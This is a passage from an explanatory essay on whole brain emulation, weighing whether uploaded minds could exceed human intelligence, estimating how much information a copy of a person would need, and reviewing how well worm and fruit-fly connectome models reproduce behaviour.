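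Shulman expects the larger gains to come from education. Teachers could try a different method on each of thousands or millions of identical students, test the results, and use the best student as the starting point for the next round. Nobody can run such a controlled experiment today, because children differ and can't repeat their childhoods. With uploads, teachers might find that a gifted person's brain could have learned much more than it did.

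A defender of the capacity argument might say that a thousand copies are a thousand minds, none of which exceeds the human limit, and that companies and governments already employ thousands of people. The AI researcher Joscha Bach has similarly argued that organizations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them stronger without changing what kind of thing they are. Sotala replies that organizations can add people but cannot make anyone think faster. They also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them pursue their own interests.

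Adding copies helps only with work that the copies can divide. Suppose a research project would take one upload 1,000 hours. For 900 of those hours it would be doing things that copies could share out, such as reading papers and checking cases. The other 100 hours consist of steps that have to happen in order, because each depends on the one before. Computer scientists calculate the benefit with Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds. If a fraction f of the work is divisible and n copies share it, then

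speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

In this example f is 0.9. The last column of the table shows what happens if every copy also runs at five times human speed.

| Copies | Speed-up from copying | Hours at human speed | Hours at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 190 | 38 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 109 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 | 20 |

Suppose a task would take one upload 1,000 hours at human speed, and 900 of those hours could be divided among copies. Ten copies would save 810 hours, but going from 100 copies to 1,000 would save only about eight. Even a billion copies could not finish in less than 100 hours at that speed. Running the uploads faster also shortens the work that can't be divided, so a modest increase in speed would save a large team more time than any number of extra copies.

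Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that people who get more computing power usually use it to tackle a larger problem rather than finish the old one sooner. Mostly, the divisible part of the work grows. If 100 copies took the full 1,000 hours, each could spend 900 of them on divisible work. Together they would do 90,000 hours of reading and checking, compared with 900 for one upload. The team might find an answer that a lone researcher would have missed. That would be a kind of gain in quality, but it would come from searching more widely, without any copy becoming more intelligent.

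Amdahl's law leaves out coordination overhead. Shulman expects this overhead to be low for copies that share values and don't mind being deleted, and he calls such a group a "superorganism". In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disagrees because people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies that do different jobs will also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the owner avoids this by always returning to one master copy, that copy may be decent at every job but worse at each than a specialist.

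Copies of one person also tend to think alike, which Hanson considers a disadvantage in creative work. It also makes them worse at checking each other's work. If an economist habitually overlooks something, a thousand copies of her will too, and a vote among them will only make the mistaken conclusion look more certain. A team of uploads from many different people would avoid this, but would lose some of the easy trust between copies that Shulman is counting on.

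A team of uploads could therefore do things that no individual or human organization could, such as work that requires a thousand copies of the best living chemist. Sotala distinguishes "intelligence," a mind's own ability to find ways of achieving its goals, from "optimization power," its whole ability to achieve them, including what it gains from allies and resources. Copying clearly increases optimization power but leaves each member's intelligence unchanged.

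### Quality of thought

The capacity argument is strongest on the question of whether an upload could have better ideas, or follow a more complicated argument, than a person with equal speed, memory and help, because copying a brain also copies its faults. Sotala describes how people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, if someone asks how much a company will have grown in five years, they may go by how fast it has grown so far. An upload of a person who does this will do it too, and running the upload faster or making more copies of it will not remove the fault.

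An upload would also inherit the brain's inefficiencies. Brains evolved under the constraints of living cells and a small energy supply, and much of what they do is of no use for abstract thought. Someone designing an AI from scratch could avoid these inefficiencies, but someone copying a brain without knowing what each part does would have to keep them.

Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that people will understand brains too poorly to reorganize ems usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". He has in mind about 1,000 tweaks, enough to make ems better workers but not a new kind of mind. In his debate with Smigrodzki, Hanson compared a brain to "spaghetti" code, which is so tangled that changing one part affects many others. He imagined someone who had dozens of old financial programs as machine code, without the source code that the programmers wrote. He thinks that working out a general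 brain from dozens of scans would be as hard as working out how to write a general financial program from those files, which would be very hard.

Smigrodzki replied that human brains are minor variations on one theme, that whole sciences are devoted to describing them, and that brains organize themselves from a fairly small number of principles. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the principles are few, or whether they would work without a mass of other detail. This resembles Hanson's disagreement with Byrnes about reverse engineering. If Byrnes is right that most of the brain runs a compact learning algorithm, an engineer who understood that algorithm could improve it, and Hanson's comparison would be misleading.

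Experience with drugs mostly supports Hanson. Small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and character. Benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, make it harder to form new memories, and some antidepressants change how people respond to emotion. But it is much easier to impair a healthy brain than to improve it, and no drug turns an average person into a great mathematician. However, a drug spreads through the whole brain and affects many kinds of cell, while someone editing an emulation could change one kind of cell in one region, see what happened, and undo the change exactly.

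Chalmers considers a more general reason for expecting a limit. Humans may be as intelligent as any system could be, or they may be at a "local maximum", where any small change would lower intelligence and only a leap to a very different design could raise it. He finds neither suggestion very plausible, but he cannot rule them out.

People differ a lot in ability, and it would be a strange coincidence if the ablest of them had reached the limit of what is possible. It is more reasonable to think that small changes would not improve the human brain, because evolution tends to keep small improvements when they appear. But evolution was working on a brain that had to fit through a birth canal and live on limited food. A change that would have killed a baby or starved an adult might be harmless in software, so small changes might improve an upload even if none would improve a living brain.

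### Ways of changing the brain model

The crudest way to improve an upload would be to imitate what people already do to brains. Shulman suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, which requires little new understanding but might also produce only modest results. Sotala suggests removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. That would help with almost any job, though the upload would still think no better than the person did on a good day.

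Someone might instead enlarge the model. Sotala cites studies that found brain size correlated with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. He takes this as a sign that more parallel processing could make a mind more intelligent, perhaps by letting it consider more things at once when making a decision. But those brains grew to their size naturally, with every part developing together, so the correlations don't show that adding neurons to an adult brain would help. The new neurons would need connections, and the rest of the brain would have to learn to use them. To benefit much, an upload might need something like a second childhood, with a larger cortex from the start. That would require a good model of how brains develop, which Hanson doubts early uploaders would have.

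The Lifeboat Foundation essay proposes intermediate changes, such as adding more synapses to each neuron or giving neurons a wider range of signaling chemicals. It argues that strengthening an existing ability may be much easier than adding a new one, because a person who can model individual neurons might be able to improve them without knowing how whole brain regions work. This is a reasonable hope, but it assumes that improving neurons would improve the whole brain, and extra synapses could cause seizures instead of helping the brain learn more.

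The most ambitious proposal is to design new mental modules, parts of a mind that specialize in one kind of information. Human vision recognizes a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, although the light that reaches the eye is quite different. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex" that would do something similar for computer programs. A programmer with one would see at a glance that two very different pieces of code do the same thing, which would be a gain in the quality of thinking as well as its speed.

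Sotala uses an example from ordinary software to suggest that improving how a mind works might achieve more than giving it a faster computer. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the people who improved the planning software could read it and knew what it was supposed to do. Sotala accepts that most of the advantages he lists depend on how easily the mind can be understood and modified, and that uploads may be harder to understand and modify than an AI designed for modification.

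Engineers might also connect an upload to a more capable AI. The combined system could be better than any human at proving theorems, but the added ability would come from the AI, just as the added ability of a record-based copy built on a stronger model would come from that model. If the AI did nearly all the work, it would be odd to say that the upload had exceeded its limits.

### Trial and error on an emulated person

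Someone could improve an upload by experiment even if nobody understood it well enough to redesign it. The Lifeboat Foundation essay suggests that an upload could copy itself, change the copy and observe the result. Sotala describes running thousands or millions of such copies, testing them over a long period for hidden problems, and deleting those that had not improved. Evolution produced human intelligence in roughly this way, without any understanding, although it took an enormous number of generations.

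In a hypothetical case where one change in a thousand raised some ability by 1 percent and the gains compounded, doubling the ability would take about 70 successful changes, and therefore about 70,000 altered copies. A laboratory with enough computing power could manage that. But the gains might shrink. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence allows a further increase of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

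Each altered copy might also be a person. Shulman expects that such experiments would leave most emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill", and that researchers could continue only if they were free to delete the failures. If uploads are conscious, as Chalmers thinks an accurate one would be, 70,000 attempts would produce tens of thousands of damaged people, whom the researchers would study for a while and then kill. Testing carefully for delayed problems would make this worse, because the failures would have to live longer.

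The original person could volunteer. Some people regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting an evening, and Shulman compares others to a soldier willing to die for her country again and again. But agreeing to deletion does not mean agreeing to weeks of psychosis. A copy may remember volunteering and still beg to stop, or it may be too impaired for anyone to know what it wants. Researchers could try some changes on emulated animals first. Tests on a mouse with a larger cortex might show whether the new tissue connects properly or causes seizures, but not whether the same change would improve a person's ideas or make her psychotic.

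A society could decide that these experiments are wrong and forbid them, which might keep uploads at a human level for a long time. But a ban is one of Chalmers's defeaters, not a limit on what uploads could become, and it might be hard to enforce. Shulman worries that fierce competition would force uploads to adopt changes that made them more productive, even at some risk of insanity or altered values. Hanson did not recommend trying to change uploads' values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, but he expected that if such methods worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them".

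### Whether the argument is valid

If the copy is accurate enough, the capacity argument is sound as far as line 3 for an unmodified upload on its first day, running alone and at human speed. The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a copy without the original's abilities would not be faithful. In practice, early uploads might well fall short of the original. Hanson expects that models that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad.

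The second premise is true, but it implies a looser limit than it seems to. A brain's capacity limits what a person could learn to do, and few people come close to that limit. Nobody knows how good a mathematician the most gifted living person could become with perfect teaching, no illness and two centuries of practice. An upload could stay within the capacity of a human brain and still become better at mathematics than anyone who has ever lived.

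The argument fails at the step from line 3 to line 4. If "more able" includes getting more done in a given time, better hardware or more copies would be enough to exceed the supposed ceiling, without any improvement to the brain model. If it means only that a single mind thinks better thoughts, the argument needs another premise, that nobody will ever find a change that makes a human brain model think better. The evidence about drugs and tangled software suggests that such changes are hard to find, but not that there are none.

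Hanson's forecast doesn't include a permanent limit on uploads' ability. He wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads would end when people either built human-level AI at a competitive cost or learned enough about the brain to change it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. Anna Salamon, who worked with Shulman on these questions, said in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulation is "not a stable resting point". Chalmers also treats uploading as a first step, and says that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would have to enhance the upload afterward.

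How long uploads stay limited to human quality of thought depends on how well people understand the brain when they can first copy one. If Hanson is right that they can copy it while understanding only its cells, the first uploads will be hard to improve. Advocates of copying the brain this way can't also assume that someone will redesign an upload soon after it first runs, unless they expect neuroscience to speed up.

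Emulation would probably teach neuroscientists much more about the brain, which Chalmers mentions as one way it could lead to more intelligent systems. Neuroscientists today cannot record every spike in even a small animal's brain, and most ways of looking closely at tissue destroy it. In an emulation, they could read the state of every neuron at every moment, change any one of them, and rerun the same thought to see what difference the change made. Some of the researchers might be uploads themselves, with the same quality of mind as today's neuroscientists but working faster than their human colleagues and in larger numbers.

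## How much information a copy would need

Copying a person, whether from a brain scan or from records, requires enough information to specify that person. Published estimates of the amount range from a few megabytes to a zettabyte, which is a thousand trillion megabytes. The people who made these estimates mostly agree about the brain's anatomy, but they were answering different questions.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and eight bits make a byte. A megabyte is a million bytes. Each larger unit (gigabyte, terabyte, petabyte, exabyte, zettabyte) is a thousand times the one before.

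| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How much learned information do adults show when tested? | About 0.2 gigabytes |
| How much can genes contribute to the brain's design? | At most 0.75 gigabytes |
| How much could someone type in a lifetime? | 22 gigabytes as plain text, or about 2 compressed |
| How much could the strengths of all the synapses hold? | About 100 terabytes |
| How much would it take to list those strengths and the wiring? | About 0.9 petabytes |
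| How much would images of the whole brain take up? | About 1 zettabyte |

### What people retain when tested

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated functional memory, the amount of learned information that people can be shown to retain. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured what went in and what came out. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the method. Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they answered questions, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would raise their scores. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses. He then converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by the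 time spent studying.

Merkle reports a rate of "very nearly two bits per second" for every kind of material, but Landauer's table, which *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces, gives 2.3 bits per second for pictures and only 1.2 for reading. Readers covered three words a second and kept about 0.4 bits from each. Seventy years contain about 1.5 billion waking seconds, so at these rates someone who looked at pictures all day would retain 3.4 billion bits, and someone who read all day would retain 1.8 billion.

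People also forget. Landauer estimated that they lose about a billionth of what they know every second, or roughly 3 percent a year. Someone who learns 2 bits a second would therefore stop gaining when forgetting caught up with learning:

2 bits per second ÷ 10⁻⁹ per second = 2 billion bits

He put the net gain over 70 years at 1.4 billion bits, or about 175 megabytes.

This figure is too high in that nobody studies during every waking second, but too low in that Landauer did not measure working memory (the small amount a person can hold in mind at once) or skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

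The result also depends on what the tester asks. In a 1973 experiment by Lionel Standing, people saw 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, and in a later test they recognized them with 83 percent accuracy. Suppose a spy used such photographs as a code, in which "seen before" means 1 and "never seen" means 0. At 80 percent accuracy, each photograph would carry

1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

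All 10,000 photographs would carry about 2,800 bits, or 0.06 bits per second of viewing, which is about a fortieth of Landauer's rate for pictures. The two results are consistent because someone who recognizes a photograph of a dog must remember something about the dog, and the code doesn't count that information. A tester who asked more questions about each photograph would find more bits.

Other methods give figures of similar size. Branwen cites an estimate by the spaced-repetition researcher Piotr Wozniak that a person can permanently learn 200–300 flashcards a year for each minute of daily review. Someone who reviewed for ten minutes a day for 80 years would therefore learn at most 240,000 cards. At a kilobyte per card, a generous allowance for a single fact, that comes to 240 megabytes. Branwen also cites Mollica and Piantadosi, who estimated in 2019 that a person's knowledge of their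 native language takes up about 1.5 megabytes, nearly all of it for the meanings of words.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use the speed at which people take in information to set a ceiling on how much a person could learn in a lifetime. One champion memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. A deck can be in about 2²²⁶ different orders, so he took in about 226 bits, or 18 per second. After reviewing many other tasks, from typing to video games, Zheng and Meister estimated that people usually think and act at about 10 bits per second. Someone who learned at that rate day and night for 100 years would acquire just under 4 gigabytes, or about 7 gigabytes at the card champion's rate.

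### What genes and a lifetime of writing can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in 0.75 gigabytes. Any genetically inherited design for the brain has to fit in that space, along with the design for the rest of the body. Zheng and Meister add the genome's 0.75 gigabytes to their figure for learning and conclude that a brain receives no more than about 5 gigabytes from nature and nurture together.

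They leave out a third contributor, chance. Genes specify types of cell and rules for growth, but not which of 86 billion neurons will connect to which. Much of that depends on small accidents during development. A genome therefore limits how complicated the inherited design can be, but not how much information it would take to describe one adult's wiring. The file would be much larger if a copy needed the accidental details.

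Written records are also small. Branwen imagines someone typing 100 words a minute during every waking minute of an 80-year life. At 16 hours a day, this person would produce 2.8 billion words, or 22.4 gigabytes of plain text. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of new information, and at five letters per word the same text would compress to under 2 gigabytes.

A real diary is much smaller. Writing for ten minutes a day for 60 years takes about 3,650 hours. At 20 words a minute, a plausible pace for someone thinking about what to write, the diarist would produce 4.4 million words, which would compress to less than 3 megabytes.

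### What the synapses could hold

Most neuroscientists think that people store what they learn mainly in the strengths of their synapses. Branwen cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues, who estimated that a synapse's strength can hold at least 4.7 bits. That is enough to distinguish about 26 levels of strength. With 170 trillion synapses,

170 trillion × 4.7 bits ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 100 terabytes

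A list of strengths is useless unless it also shows which neurons each synapse joins. If the file groups synapses by the neuron that sends the signal, each entry only has to identify the neuron that receives it. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. The addresses therefore take up nearly eight times as much space as the strengths:

170 trillion × 36 bits ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 770 terabytes

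The total is just under 0.9 petabytes. Some of this could be compressed, because neurons connect mostly to others nearby. If a neuron's possible partners were limited to a million, for example, each address would need only 20 bits.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows 100 bits for each synapse, including its type and position on the dendrite, for a total of about 2 petabytes. It also allows 1,000 bits for each neuron's own properties, such as how easily it fires, but this adds only about 11 terabytes because there are about 2,000 times as many synapses as neurons.

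Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives storage estimates for most of its levels of detail:

| Level | What the model stores | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 million links between brain regions, at 3 bytes each | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 10¹³ links between groups of neurons, at 5 bytes each | 50 |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ synapses, at 8 bytes each | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments of neurons, with 10 one-byte variables each | 10,000 |
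| 6 | 10¹⁶ compartments, with 100 chemical concentrations each | 1 million |
| 7 | The same compartments, with 1,000 proteins and other chemicals each | 10 million |
| 8 | The same, with 10 states for each protein | 100 million |
| 9 | The same, with 100 states or locations for each chemical | 1 billion |
| 10 | 10²⁵ single molecules, at 31 bytes each | 310 trillion |

Most of the difference between the 8,000 terabytes (8 petabytes) for a network of spiking neurons and the 0.9 petabytes comes from the number of synapses. The roadmap assumed 10¹⁵, about six times the newer estimate of 170 trillion. With 170 trillion synapses at 8 bytes each, the same model would need about 1.4 petabytes.

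The disagreement about the necessary level of detail is larger. Most participants in the 2007 workshop put it between levels 4 and 6, which would take from 8 petabytes to an exabyte of storage. However, a team may not have to measure everything its model stores. A level 6 model must track chemical concentrations while it runs, but many of them might settle to normal values if the team started them at typical ones. The team would then need to measure only the concentrations that hold lasting information about the person.

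The largest practical estimate is for storing the scan images. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimeters, or 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes measuring 10 nanometers on each side. At one byte per cube, a scan would fill 1.2 zettabytes. Scaling up the Wellcome Trust's figure of 500 petabytes for a mouse brain gives the same result, since a human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

Nearly all of this data results from storing the scan as images. A photograph of a printed page can take up a thousand times as much space as the text on it, because the file records every patch of blank paper. Similarly, most of the cubes in a brain scan show a piece of a cell's interior that looks like the piece beside it. Once software has traced the cells, the team could keep a few petabytes and discard the rest. Discarding the images early would be risky, because they would be the only record of any feature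 the team had overlooked.

### Why the synapses have so much more room

The 800 trillion bits that synaptic strengths could hold are nearly a million times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits. People often ignore this gap. For instance, AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* estimates that the brain "probably stores" 10–100 terabytes of data, which is about the most the synapses could hold.

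One possible explanation is that people learn a great deal that Landauer did not test, including how to balance, catch a ball and recognize a voice. To fill 100 terabytes in 70 years, someone would have to store more than 500,000 bits every waking second. The senses supply enough information for this, since the optic nerve alone can carry up to 100 million bits per second. Branwen quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that people have far more synapses than seconds of life, and that only perception could supply enough information to set all those synapses.

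Zheng and Meister doubt that people store much of it. They give the example of kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. In an ordinary room a kitten sees edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Even a kitten that learned this perfectly would have gained only

log₂(180/40) ≈ 2.2 bits

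The same lesson applies everywhere in the visual field, so it is still only about two bits even if it changes thousands of circuits.

This example shows that learning can alter a lot of wiring while adding little information. It is weaker evidence about skills, because a pianist has learned far more than a range of angles. The New York Times (2024) reported an objection from the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who said that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious control people use to stand and walk. He is right, but using a skill is different from learning it. A person who sends thousands of corrections to her leg muscles every minute isn't storing a new memory each time.

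The size of artificial systems gives a rough idea of how much storage skills need. Branwen cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observed in 2019 that models of about 500 megabytes could match or nearly match people on many visual tasks. Vision may occupy as much as a fifth of the brain. These models couldn't do everything human vision does, and robots still move less skillfully than people. But even if unconscious skills took up 100 gigabytes, they would fill only a thousandth of the synapses' capacity.

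People may also retain much more than tests reveal. Someone may fail to recall a childhood drawing until a friend mentions the right detail, and no tester can supply every such cue. Landauer reduced this problem by asking people to recognize things instead of recalling them without a cue. He can't have eliminated it, but even if his tests had missed 99 percent of what people retain, the true figure would be 140 billion bits, and the synapses could still hold more than 5,000 times as much.

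The remaining explanation is redundancy, in the broad sense that the brain uses many synapses to store each bit. Byrnes defends this explanation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. With 100 trillion synapses, that is at most about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

He reaches this estimate by comparing people with language models. He thinks about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge that a 2022 language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits, and multiplies by ten to cover the whole cortex, which gives about 100 billion. As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same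 amount. He thinks that rate is, if anything, too high.

The comparison assumes that the rest of the cortex stores information about as densely as the part that handles language, and that a language model's file size is a fair guide to how much space human knowledge requires. Byrnes has since discussed a figure of 100 gigabytes instead of 10, and says the change makes little difference to his wider argument. He lists this reasoning among the places where he could be badly wrong, in which case an AGI might need 10–100 terabytes.

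Byrnes has a good explanation of why a brain would store information so wastefully. A computer can keep a fact in one place and fetch it whenever a program needs it. In a brain, synapses both store information and calculate with it, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Byrnes thinks the primary visual cortex, for example, consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a small part of the visual field. Each patch probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a programmer would write one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the whole visual cortex makes up only 18 percent of the cortex, and he has no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

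The redundancy doesn't seem to consist of spare neurons. Zheng and Meister point out that many types of neuron in a fruit fly exist in only two copies, one on each side of the brain. In people, a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave part of the visual field blind, which would not happen if cells elsewhere did the same job. Many synapses within one patch of tissue could still store a single memory together, which would protect it if a few synapses failed but not if the whole patch died.

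Landauer suspected that the extra capacity was useful. He suggested that researchers stop looking for economical ways to store memories and look for ones in which "marvels are produced by profligate use of capacity". One such marvel might be recalling a whole memory from a small part of it. Extra capacity may also help with learning. Branwen notes that engineers find it easier to train large artificial networks than small ones, and can often shrink a network after training without losing much performance. If brains are similar, compressing an upload to a few gigabytes might preserve what the person knew but make it harder for her to learn anything new.

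The small estimates therefore do little to help a team that copies a brain without understanding it. Suppose the synapses in one patch of cortex hold a thousand times more detail than the memories they store. Until somebody knows how the brain encodes those memories, the team can't tell which details to discard and has to record them all. Picking out the gigabytes that matter from petabytes of data requires the kind of understanding that Byrnes wants researchers to have before they upload anyone.

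### A shared model plus one person's differences

Branwen's idea of starting from an average brain and adding only one person's differences would let many uploads share most of their data. If the shared model takes up S bytes and each person's differences take up d, then storing N people takes

S + N × d

With a shared model of 0.9 petabytes and 10 gigabytes of differences per person, 1,000 people would need 0.91 petabytes. Storing a complete brain for each of them would take 900 petabytes.

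The figures already given suggest a value for d:

| Part of the difference file | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic differences from a reference genome | Under 0.1 megabytes | 125 megabytes |
| What the person has learned | 175 megabytes | 12.5 gigabytes |
| 1,000 scores for traits and abilities, at 5 bits each | 625 bytes | 625 bytes |
| Accidents of development | 0 | Unknown |

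The low genetic estimate covers only 500,000 common variants, each with three possible values, while the high one covers a whole genome compressed against the reference genome. For learning, the low estimate is Landauer's and the high one is Byrnes's 100 billion bits. Both learning estimates include knowledge that most people share, such as what a chair is, which would already be in the shared model. Excluding chance differences in development, d comes to between 0.2 and 13 gigabytes.

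Small differences can still matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme, COMT, measurably affects how people think. Recording which version someone has takes only a couple of bits, but leaving them out could make the copy think differently.

According to the same memo, a small file would not be enough, because a scan must extract "petabytes of information unique to a specific individual". The memo grants that genes and other people's scans might supply some of this information, but argues that a vast amount presumably comes from a lifetime of experience. Two brains surely do differ by petabytes when compared synapse by synapse, but this doesn't show how many of those differences affect what the two people remember, say or do.

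Ten gigabytes would be enough only if the complete list of connections and their strengths contained almost 90,000 times as much detail as the copy needs. The rest would have to be the same in everyone, redundant or irrelevant. If just 1 percent of the list were both unique to the person and important, the copy would need about 9 terabytes. No existing experiment comes close to ruling out that possibility.

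The main reason for doubt is that chance affects how each brain develops. Suppose chance wiring made one woman unusually good at hearing small differences in pitch. If that ability depends on a few properties of her auditory cortex, such as how sharply its neurons respond to each frequency, a few numbers would be enough to reproduce it. If it depends on the particular arrangement of millions of connections, the file would have to describe that arrangement, or engineers would have to find another way to give the model the same ability.

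The difference file would also be hard to write, because synapses in different human brains don't match up the way lines do in two copies of a program. An instruction to strengthen synapse number 4,812 would mean nothing in the shared model. Two people who know the same song store it in different sets of connections, so the file would have to describe the song, and engineers would then have to get the shared model to store it in its own wiring. They could do this directly if they understood how the cortex encodes songs. Otherwise, they might train the model on descriptions or recordings of the person's experiences and hope it learned the same things the person did.

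The teaching would have to capture more than isolated facts. A woman who was bitten by a dog at six may know that dogs are usually harmless and still cross the street to avoid one. A file that listed the bite and her beliefs about dogs would also have to make the model hesitate when it saw a dog. Encoding that hesitation may take few extra bits, but researchers would have to know about it.

Even if a few gigabytes would be enough to specify a person, that person's records may not contain the right information. The compressed diary holds less than 3 megabytes, about a sixtieth of even Landauer's figure, and most people write less than that. Much of a diary also repeats what the shared model would already contain, such as how English works and what people usually do at weddings.

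Records could be more useful when combined with an imperfect scan. Branwen asks whether diaries might make up for a badly preserved brain. If part of the tissue had decayed, the shared model could supply what that region usually looks like, the surviving tissue around it would limit what the missing part could have been, and the diaries might restore some of the memories. The result would be a mixture of the person and a typical human, and it might be impossible to tell exactly which parts came from the person.

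### Why a small file could still hold a capable mind

The 10-gigabyte file contains only the person's differences from a shared model, and most of the ability is in the shared model, so the file's small size doesn't mean the person is simple. Similarly, a programmer can make a large chess program stronger with a file of changes a few lines long, but those lines can't play chess without the rest of the program.

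Even a complete mind might need less storage than the brain's anatomy suggests, because the amount a system stores is a poor measure of what it can do. An encyclopedia on a memory stick holds more facts than any person knows, but it can't solve problems. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, takes up about 300 megabytes by Branwen's estimate, less than a millionth of a petabyte. This shows that superhuman ability at a very difficult task can fit in that little space, but general intelligence might not, since Go is a narrow skill.

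Byrnes thinks that humans are more capable than the AI systems of 2023 because they can work out how to do things they have never done before, and that this ability comes mainly from how people learn and think, not from a larger store of knowledge. If so, Landauer's billion bits do not limit intelligence. Two people could each retain a billion bits, and one could still solve problems the other could not, because she had learned more useful things or was better at combining them.

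Even if the file were small, the upload would need a lot of memory to run. The genome takes up less than a gigabyte but produces a brain with 170 trillion synapses. Someone running the shared model would likewise have to expand the file into a full set of neurons and connections and keep them all in memory. Engineers could avoid this only if they knew how to do the brain's work with fewer parts.

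## What brain maps have reproduced so far

Researchers can use animals whose brains they have already mapped to test which details of a brain a copy must record. The simplest hypothesis is that a model needs little more than the wiring to behave like the animal. Wiring here means which neurons connect, through how many synapses, and whether each connection excites or inhibits.

### A checklist for emulations

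Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by what a model must contain. The last column of the table shows how the most widely used model of a fruit fly's brain, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, compares.

| Property | Minimal brain emulation | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, with verified synapses | Nearly complete for the brain |
| Neurons included | Roughly the whole body's | The brain's only |
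| Cell types | Diverse, perhaps including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Time resolution | Microseconds or finer | A tenth of a millisecond |

Zanichelli and colleagues treat this standard only as an entry requirement. They also scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

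The standard is open to dispute. It requires compartments and growing connections, although its authors say nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. If simpler neurons are enough, a model could fail the checklist and still behave just like the animal. A missing feature is therefore a reason to look for a failure in the model's behavior, but not proof of one.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but nobody has emulated it faithfully yet. Scientists published its first connectome in 1986 and have since completed about ten more, covering both sexes and several ages.

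BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the most detailed attempts. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons and divides each into compartments. Its builders adjusted the connections until the activity of the model's neurons rose and fell together much as it does in recordings of real worms. The network drives a simulated body with 96 muscles, which wriggles toward food in a zigzag, and the body's movement changes what the sensory neurons detect. But the model includes only 45 percent of the worm's neurons, half the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model. And because the builders fitted the connections to recordings, the model's success doesn't show that the wiring alone was enough to reproduce the worm's neural activity.

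There is direct evidence from worms that a wiring map alone isn't enough to predict neural activity. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which signals spread through the worm's nervous system differently from what its anatomy predicts. Recordings could fill the gap, but the best ones capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

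### The fruit fly's brain

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by treating every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Such a unit adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires when the total gets high enough:

20 ms × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

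5 ms × dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts and g is the signal arriving from other neurons. When v passes −45, the neuron fires and returns to −52. After a short delay, the spike changes g in each neuron it reaches by

W = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

The sign is positive if the sending neuron probably releases an excitatory transmitter, and negative if it probably releases an inhibitory one. Under these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses, so most neurons fire only when several others do.

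The builders tuned only one number, the 0.275, so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. Nobody had fitted the model to those results, so they are the best evidence that wiring matters a great deal.

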